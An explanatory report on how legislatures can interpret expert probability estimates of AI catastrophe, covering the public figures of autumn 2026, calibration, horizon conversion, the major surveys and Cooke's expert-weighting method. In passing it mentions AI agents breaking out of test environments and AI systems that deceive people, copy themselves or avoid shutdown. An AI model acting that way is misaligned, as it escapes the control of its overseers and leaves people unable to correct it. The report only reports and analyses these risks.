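# How Legislatures Should Weigh Expert Probability Estimates of AI Catastrophe

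## The estimates legislators hear and the terms needed to read them

An expert estimate of AI catastrophe is the probability that a researcher, forecaster or company executive assigns to artificial intelligence causing mass death, human extinction or a comparable disaster. People in the field call it "p(doom)". AI has never caused such an event, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases, and published estimates range from near zero to 99.99%. For years the estimates circulated mostly among AI researchers and their critics, but in September 2026 they reached the general public and legislators.

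### The public estimates of September and October 2026

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Coxon was describing what insiders think is possible and gave no probability. Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values, gave one. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Hubinger considers the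 risk from existing models low but worries about later systems that could improve themselves.

Other figures followed. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of the field, told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He had earlier given 10–20% within three decades, as Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues noted in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (2025). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, in a video that Reuters described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2025 saw a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The highest of the new figures came on October 3 from Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security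 Institute, a government body that tests AI models. His *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

Most sceptics give no number, which makes their views harder to compare with these estimates. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. (In the article, he uses "zero concerns" about the year's incidents of AI agents breaking out of their test environments.) His closest statement to a figure, in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which sets an upper limit only for a reader who already has a number for nuclear war. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No,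 Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, gives an argument instead of a percentage. He objects that nobody has shown in detail how a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would get from wanting to kill everyone to doing it. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) also gives no percentage. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, he calls predictions of imminent extinction irresponsible, arguing that AI has so far improved only parts of itself under human direction and has never sustained the process alone.

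Some estimates are low. According to an article in Scientific American, forecasters often put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0 to 10%, though the article started from doubts that such predictions help policymakers. But an average of the figures in the news will mostly reflect the views of people who are worried. It will leave out LeCun, Marcus and Klainerman, as well as Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wrote that he does not know his probability of literal extinction and finds the pace of development "frankly terrifying".

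### What a probability of a single event means

Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows. It commits him to treating certain bets as fair. If a ticket pays $100 when some event happens and nothing otherwise, a person who thinks $10 is a fair price to buy or sell it gives the event a probability of 10%. This bet doesn't work for extinction, since no winner would be alive to collect, but the worried party can be paid first. He takes $100 now and pays back a larger sum in ten years if people are still here. Leaving interest aside, someone at 10% breaks even on a repayment of $111, because 0.9 × 111 is about 100. Someone at 50% would agree to repay $200. A sceptic at 0.1% gains, on average, from lending the $100 at any repayment above $100.10, so the sceptic and the person at 10% would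 both expect to gain from a repayment between $100.10 and $111.

A weather forecast also gives a probability for a single event, and everyone understands "10% chance of rain tomorrow". People have reason to trust it, because forecasters have issued thousands of such numbers and anyone can compare them with the rain that fell. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that people give AI estimates the same trust without good reason. He writes that most people who hear "10%" from an alignment lead take it for an expert measurement, although no field has a track record of predicting AI-caused extinction. Hinton partly agrees, and told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

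The objection affects how far to trust the number but does not make it meaningless, and describing the risk in words instead is often worse. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). One reader will take "meaningful" as 2% and another as 40%, and neither will notice that they disagree.

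The source of the uncertainty also matters. Before a fair coin is tossed, the 50% probability of heads reflects chance, and studying the coin will not improve the estimate. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the probability is still 50%, but only because nobody has looked. Analysts call this lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty, and it accounts for most of the gap between LeCun's and Irving's estimates. Irving says his 50% is not precise and means that several of the most basic debates about AI remain open. He also expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, so he does not see the missing knowledge as a reason to wait.

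Estimates that reflect a lack of knowledge can change quickly. The blogger Liam Robins put his p(doom) at 3.38% in 2025. A year later, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) raised it fivefold. An estimate that can change this much in a year is too uncertain to justify two decimal places.

### Calibration, odds, median and mean

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 100 different events a 10% chance, about ten should happen if the forecaster is well calibrated. If thirty happen, the estimates were too low. Because of chance, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually see between four and sixteen happen when the events are independent, so a handful of forecasts is weak evidence about calibration.

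The outcome of a single forecast shows even less about a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose AI has not killed everyone by 2036. Hubinger, who put the risk at 10%, thought that outcome 90% likely, and a sceptic who put it at 0.1% thought it 99.9% likely. Survival therefore favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.11 (0.999 divided by 0.9). If everyone does die, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

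Odds express a probability as the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 50% is 1 to 1. Odds are most useful near the ends of the scale, where percentages hide large differences. The 99.99% in Axios' list, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, is odds of 9,999 to 1. An estimate of 99% is odds of 99 to 1, about a hundredth of his, though the two percentages look nearly the same. The same is true at the low end, for 1% and 0.01%.

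When several experts answer, a summary usually reports the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. If five witnesses tell a committee 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%, the median is 2% and the mean is 12.6%, and a newspaper could report either as what the experts think. If the most worried witness moves from 50% to 99%, the mean rises to 22.4% and the median stays at 2%.

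### Four labels for every estimate

To compare two estimates, a reader needs to know what event each one covers, its time horizon, the conditions it assumes and who gave it. Few of the figures from that autumn included all four details.

| Respondent | Figure | Event | Horizon | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | none given | Maxwell |
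| Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | three decades | none given | Snoswell and colleagues |
| Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | human extinction | none given | none given | The Jerusalem Post |
| Irving, formerly UK AI Security Institute | about 50% | everyone dies | none given for the deaths | none given | Irving |
| Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | none given | Axios |
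| Christiano, OpenAI board | "I expect" | permanent loss of control | none given | superintelligence without more robust alignment | Axios |

The estimates differ most in which event they cover. As Axios explains, some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Because the wider event includes extinction, a person's probability for it must be at least as high as their probability for extinction, and it can be far higher. Amodei's 25%, for example, is compatible with an extinction estimate of either 24% or 1%.

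Time horizons are often lost or changed when estimates are retold. CBS News' headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives no date. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes Hubinger's figure to Coxon and shortens the decade to about four years, although the article itself gets both right. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) also uses the shortened date. Irving's estimate is easy to misread even in his own words. His "two to 10 years" is the period in which human actions will settle the outcome, and he does not say when the deaths would come. Without any horizon, the question has a trivial answer, because the probability that humanity eventually dies out is one, as Marcus points out in another essay.

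A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens. Christiano's sentence about losing control is one, because it begins with "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment". Someone who thinks that case is 25% likely, and loss of control 80% likely if it happens, puts only a 20% probability on losing control by that route. Maxwell's opening summary wrongly attaches a condition, "without proper safeguards", to Hubinger's figure, which Hubinger's post does not do. Legislatures in particular need to know which kind of estimate they have, because an unconditional one already includes the forecaster's guess about what governments will do. A forecaster who expects strict laws has already counted their effect.

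A respondent's position can also affect the estimate they give. Hubinger posted weeks before a stock offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, Axios reported, and some people took the post for marketing. LeCun, who says that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", has founded an AI company. Marcus makes a more useful distinction. People inside the companies can testify to what their colleagues believe, but he sees less reason to credit them with expertise about how the world works outside their technical field, and a path to extinction would depend on much that lies outside it.

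### Putting different horizons on one scale

Estimates with different horizons can be compared by converting each to a yearly probability. If the yearly probability is constant at *r*, the chance of no catastrophe in *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so a total probability *p* over *n* years gives *r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*). Ten percent over a decade is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1% a year, while 10% by 2100, 74 years away, is about 0.14% a year. Dividing *p* by *n* gives nearly the same answer when *p* is small but understates the rate when *p* is large. For 50% over a decade, it gives 5% a year instead of 6.7%.

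| Estimate | Average per year | Same rate over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in ten years (Hubinger's lower limit) | 1.05% | 10% |
| 10–20% in thirty years (Hinton) | 0.35–0.74% | 3.5–7.2% |
| 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| 10% by the end of 2030 (the headlines) | 2.4% | 22% |

Converted to annual rates, Hinton's range is lower than Hubinger's figure, though it looks at least as high. The headlines that moved Hubinger's date to 2030 more than doubled the annual rate his estimate implies. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who has reached no firm view himself, remarks in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is "not an extreme position". That is 6.9% a year, nearly fifty times the annual rate implied by a 10% chance by 2100.

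Assuming a constant annual rate makes the estimates easier to compare, but hardly anyone believes the risk is constant. Hubinger thinks today's models pose little risk, so most of his 10% must fall in the later years of the decade, and 1% would be a poor guess for 2027. Irving's and Nanda's figures can't be converted to a yearly rate because they have no end date.

### What a legislature has to decide

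Legislatures pass statutes, vote budgets, delegate powers to ministers and agencies, and hold inquiries. Soon after Coxon's thread, politicians in Washington and London were calling for a ban on superintelligence or a treaty to govern it. A 10% estimate alone is not enough to decide any of these matters. To write a statute, members need to know which conduct creates the danger and how much a rule would reduce it. To set a budget, they need to know how much a given sum would reduce the danger. To delegate a power, they have to specify the circumstances in which the agency may use it, and to hold an inquiry, they need a disagreement that evidence could narrow. Two days after Coxon resigned, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not said what anyone was supposed to do.

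The relevant figure for a vote is how much the measure would change the probability of catastrophe. Gowers uses such a figure when he writes that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. He means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Cutting a 10% risk by 0.1% of itself, to 9.99%, would save about 820,000 lives in expectation. A committee should therefore ask a witness who cites "a 0.1% reduction" whether they mean percentage points or a share of the existing risk.

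## What the surveys and forecasting panels asked and found

A survey or forecasting panel asks many people the same written question. This removes some of the confusion in the public estimates, because everyone is judging the same event, usually with the same deadline. Comparing one survey with another is still confusing. Medians from the main surveys and panels range from 0.12% to 25%, and a figure of 62%, which looks comparable, is for an event that might kill as few as 50 people.

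### The 2022 tournament and the 2023 survey

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The superforecasters had been selected for unusual accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions about the following two years. Participants made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another, with bonus payments for success.

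The 29 AI experts gave a median of 3% for AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the 88 superforecasters gave 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Those who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biological and nuclear risks, so an estimate of AI risk seems to reflect partly how dangerous a person thinks the world is in general. Each median also hides a huge range. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, even leaving out the people who answered zero. (Later scores on the tournament's short-range questions did not settle which group to trust.)

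The 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts reached far more people but asked much less of each. It invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Its best-known question asked how likely AI progress is to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports that the 1,321 people who answered it in the survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question set no deadline, and it included futures in which everyone survives but humans permanently lose power.

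Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described those results as "coming soon". Early in 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, still treated the 2023 edition as the latest large expert survey. The 5% that people still quote therefore reflects opinion from autumn 2023.

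### The newer panels

The most useful current figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), because it asks the same people about several time horizons and conditions. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy analysts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Experts forecast the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, or more than 800 million people at today's population. They gave forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

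| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society and governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to come first and provoke protective laws.

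The 62% comes from LEAP, which also asked about such smaller accidents. It is the median expert's probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Respondents most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

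*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) set a threshold for catastrophe between LEAP's two. It counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk and, in late 2025, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries who worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

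The highest estimate, a mean of 21.5% within five years, was for "dangerous capabilities". This category covers AI systems that become able to deceive people, design weapons or spread copies of themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or an AI with the wrong goals. This estimate applies if governments and companies continue their existing practices and add no protections specific to AI. With "pragmatic mitigations", the estimate fell but stayed above 10%.

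A headline about a 21.5% chance of catastrophe would mislead most readers, because a costly enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. One respondent might have been picturing a financial crash and another a pandemic, and both would fall at the same level of the scale. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which the scale places alongside one million deaths, may belong closer to 100 million, and they warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line. The experts also put all 24 risks above 5%, even with mitigations. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one turning catastrophic within five years would be at least 71%. The categories overlap, so the implied chance is lower, and adding up the individual figures would overstate it.

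People who work on preventing existential catastrophe gave the highest median estimate for an outcome close to extinction. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question did not mention AI, so these estimates also cover nuclear war, engineered pandemics and any other cause.

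The table below puts these collections side by side. It also includes a 2023 study that brought together people chosen because they disagreed.

| Respondents | Event | Horizon | Condition | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament: AI experts | AI causes extinction | 2100 | none | median | 3% |
| 2022 tournament: superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2100 | none | median | 0.38% |
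| 2023 study: 11 "concerned" participants | AI causes existential catastrophe | 2100 | none | median | 20% |
| 2023 study: 11 "sceptics" | AI causes existential catastrophe | 2100 | none | median | 0.12% |
| 2023 AI Impacts survey: 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | none | none | median (mean) | 5% (16.2%) |
| 2025 Delphi study: 272 experts | over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | five years | no new AI-specific protections | mean | 21.5% |
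| 2026 summit: 59 attendees | extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | none | median | 25% |
| 2026 LEAP: experts | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | slow progress / rapid progress | median | 2% / 10% |
| 2026 LEAP: experts | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | end of 2050 | none | median | 62% |

### How the wording changes the answer

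The organisers of the 2022 tournament also tested two ways of asking members of the public about human extinction by 2100 from any cause. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, it was 1 in 30 million, more than a million times lower. Because the second version both switched to odds and added examples, the examples may explain more of the difference than the odds do.

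Nobody ran the same test on the experts. In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an institute employee argued that the effect would be weaker for experts, because most already had views on the subject, and for superforecasters, because they are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that an effect a thousand times weaker would still be enormous. Both points seem right. Until somebody runs the test, a median of 3% from people who answered in percentages may partly reflect the format.

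Wording certainly affects AI researchers to some degree. In the AI Impacts survey, different respondents saw different versions of the extinction question, and between 41.2% and 51.4% of them put the probability above 10%, depending on the version, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. The highest share came from a version that asked specifically about humans failing to control advanced AI. That is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so it should have drawn lower answers. Adding a limit of 100 years, on the other hand, left the central figure at 5%. Either researchers expect nearly all the danger to fall within a century or they paid little attention to the deadline. (IFLScience calls the 5% a mean. The mean for the version without a deadline was more than three times as high.)

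A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question about what worries them most about AI, and 3.4% of 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by other misuse and misinformation. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, takes this as a corrective to the headlines about extinction. It does correct the impression that researchers think about little else, but it doesn't conflict with the AI Impacts median, because a person who puts extinction at 5% and a flood of misinformation at 95% could reasonably name misinformation.

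In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Answers to policy questions like this don't reveal how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may want a slowdown because so much is at stake, while someone who puts it at 30% may oppose one because they expect less careful developers to take the lead.

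Survey organisers sometimes misdescribe their own questions. LEAP's first report, in 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The question had asked respondents to predict what share of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to reality. The answers were therefore forecasts of vote shares, not probabilities of the scenarios. An expert who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Readers objected, and the institute corrected the text.

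The correction matters to anyone who wants a single figure from LEAP's risk forecasts. To combine 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress into an unconditional probability, an analyst has to weight each scenario by how likely it is. The 23% and 28% are forecasts of votes, not the probabilities of the scenarios. Without those probabilities, a committee can reasonably infer only that the panel's unconditional figure lies between 2% and 10%, assuming that the risk under moderate progress also falls in that range.

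### Who gets asked and who answers

About 14% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited took part. Their median represents the whole group only if the other 86% hold similar views, and some of those who declined did so because they disliked the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Several required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine better than people at every task, which not all researchers accept. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation,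 as she does most unsolicited requests. She suspects such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard, and she objected that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences.

Other critics noted that AI Impacts has received funds from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace answered that her colleagues hold more varied views than people think, and that she has written one of the best accounts of the arguments against AI causing extinction. She also defended asking the question, saying that it matters whether most researchers regard existential risk as a concern and that at least one survey should find out.

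The funding is a reason to check the questions, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong. Dietterich's other complaint, that most respondents were not "performing a careful risk analysis", is harder to answer. AI Impacts did not ask respondents to justify their figures, so the survey records their estimates but shows little about how carefully they made them. The 5% is also too high if sceptics refuse such surveys more often than worried researchers do, but nobody has measured whether they do.

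The tournament demanded much more effort, and its experts may not have been representative. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Part of the gap between 3% and 0.38% may therefore come from which experts were willing to spend months debating existential risk.

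Selection is strongest where people choose to attend an event about the danger. At the 2026 summit, the lowest of the 59 answers was 5%, the same as the median in the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked a Harvard audience a version of the AI Impacts question, and the median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range. The wording and date also differed from the AI Impacts survey, but the study gives the audience's self-selection as a likely reason for the higher median.

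LEAP recruited by profession, but the choice of profession seems to matter little. In its early questions about AI progress, 7.8% of the comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Adding more economists to a panel would probably not change its median much, but inviting only people who already work on preventing extinction probably would.

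### How much of the spread is real disagreement

The same LEAP panel answered every version of the question, so its answers show how much the time horizon and the assumed pace of AI progress affect the estimates. For the same event, the median rises from 0.08% for 2030 with slow progress to 10% for 2100 with rapid progress, a factor of 125. The estimates also depend heavily on the threshold of harm. For 2050, the panel's 62% for the smaller event is between 12 and 62 times its figures for the death of a tenth of humanity.

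Matching the questions more closely narrows the gap between the summit's 25% and LEAP's estimates. LEAP's 10% for rapid AI progress is a fairer comparison than its 2% for slow progress, because the people at the summit mostly expected fast progress, with a median date of 2033 for AI that can do over 90% of today's jobs. The summit's question also covered every cause, and for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, LEAP's experts gave a median of 15% if AI progress is rapid. Even the 25% and 15% may not be estimates of the same thing, because permanent disempowerment without deaths counts only in the summit's question, and a plague that kills a billion people and then ends counts only in LEAP's.

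However, this matched comparison assumes rapid AI progress, so it leaves out the dispute over whether progress will be rapid, which is one of the main things experts disagree about.

Differences in questions or timing can't explain the gap in the tournament, because both groups answered the same questions in the same months. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. It was 37 times as high for 2050 (1.1% against 0.03%) and 200 times as high for 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%). The difference in percentage points, however, was larger for later dates, rising from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. It is the more useful measure for a member who wants to know how many expected deaths are in dispute. The ratios show that the two groups differed most about how soon AI could become dangerous.

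In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, to find out why such groups differ. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and asked them for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a comparable collapse, by 2100. The concerned participants were all domain experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote and held video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute these changes to the arguments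 they had heard.

The organisers tested four explanations. One was that the two sides had not engaged properly or had misunderstood each other. The hours they spent, the quality of the participants and each group's ability to summarise the other's case all counted against this. However, a reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out that group's opening claim, that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right".

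Another possibility was that the groups expected different things in the next few years, in which case events by 2030 would bring their estimates closer. The participants searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer to such a question would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair from the two groups. The sceptics were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments but would change their estimates if somebody demonstrated dangerous behaviour in a real system.

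Long-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought that AI better than people at almost all economically relevant work would very likely exist by 2100 (88% for the concerned, 90% for the sceptics). But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% probability, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of bad outcomes that includes extinction, a large fall in population and very low human well-being. These answers show that a person who gives 0.12% for 2100 may still consider AI very dangerous, and many of the sceptics called their own figures worryingly high. The answers don't prove that the sceptics merely expect extinction later, because the thousand-year question covered more outcomes as well as a longer period.

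The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to arguments with several theoretical steps. One reader of the study thought that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, since there are no precedents. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that its argument is wrong too.

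Since the organisers picked the participants for their disagreement, the ratio of 167 between the two medians doesn't measure how common either view is. The adversarial collaboration is better evidence about why people disagree. The remaining differences concerned how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for such a system to kill everyone, and how well society will respond to the danger. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that different definitions account for much of the apparent disagreement in forecasts of advanced AI in general, but that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions.

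## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The surveys and panels report medians, which count all respondents equally, however well they estimate probabilities. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more influence to experts who do well on a test. He named it the classical model because it resembles classical hypothesis testing. Engineers and scientists have since used it to study nuclear safety, volcanoes, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets. Cooke recalls in an interview, *Building on Foundations* (2021), that a European Union guide to the procedure came out of the nuclear work of the 1990s.

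The test consists of seed questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a panel on food-borne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The 48 experts estimated how many of the 11,277 raw ground beef samples that inspectors tested for Salmonella in 2016 were positive. The answer was 200, and the experts' central estimates averaged 533.

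In the classical model, experts answer each question with three numbers rather than a single best guess. They judge that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the first number, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 95% chance of falling below the third. They answer the target questions, the ones the client cares about, in the same form. The method needs seed questions that resemble the targets, and whether anyone can write them for AI catastrophe is a separate problem.

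### From answers to weights

The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, if an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest. Statistical accuracy measures how well the expert's record fits this pattern. It is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from the pattern by luck. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

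To calculate it, the analyst takes the share of true values that fell in each bin (*s*ₖ), divides it by the expected share (*p*ₖ), takes the natural logarithm and multiplies by *s*ₖ. The sum over the four bins, times twice the number of questions (*N*), gives the discrepancy *D*:

*D* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

statistical accuracy = probability that χ²₃ ≥ *D*

Here χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, the usual reference distribution for a discrepancy across four bins. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum.

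Suppose expert A answers ten seed questions, and the four bins contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true values. The sum is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45), or 0.075. Multiplying by 20 gives a *D* of 1.5 and a statistical accuracy of 0.68. For expert B, the bins contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 of the true values. B is overconfident, since six of the ten values lie outside B's 90% ranges when only one would be expected. *D* is 15, and the statistical accuracy is about 0.002.

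An expert could do well on this score by giving enormous ranges, so the model also rewards information, which measures how concentrated the answers are. For each question the analyst finds the interval that covers every expert's numbers and the true value, and widens it by 10% at each end. If *r*ₖ is the share of this interval that the expert's bin *k* takes up, then:

information = average over the questions of Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ)

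The score is zero for an expert who spreads the probability evenly over the whole interval, and it rises as the ranges narrow. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that statistical accuracy reaches a cut-off, α:

weight = statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy ≥ α; otherwise 0

The analyst rescales the weights to add up to 1, then uses them to average the experts' distributions for each target question. This weighted average is called a linear pool, and it is one of several ways to combine estimates.

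The table adds a cautious expert, C, who gives very wide ranges. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same three numbers for all ten questions. The interval for the information score then runs from 0 to 120.

| Expert | 5%, 50% and 95% answers | True values in each bin | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight with no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 60, 90 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 95% |
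| B (overconfident) | 54, 60, 66 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 1% |
| C (cautious) | 10, 60, 110 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 4% |

B's ranges are a fifth as wide as A's, which makes B's information score nearly five times as high. B still gets less weight than A, because B's statistical accuracy is almost 400 times lower. Statistical accuracy often varies by several powers of ten within a panel, and information varies much less, so accuracy usually determines the weights. C's ranges contained every correct answer, but they are so wide that they are of little use.

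The analyst sets the cut-off by trying every possible value, scoring each resulting pool as if it were another expert, and keeping the value whose pool has the highest product on the seed questions. In this example the best pool is A alone, which gives a 90% range of 30 to 90. Equal weighting of all three would give about 16 to 104. The choice of weighting could matter much more on a target question. If A, B and C put the probability of some event at 2%, 30% and 10%, equal weighting gives 14% and the classical model gives 2%.

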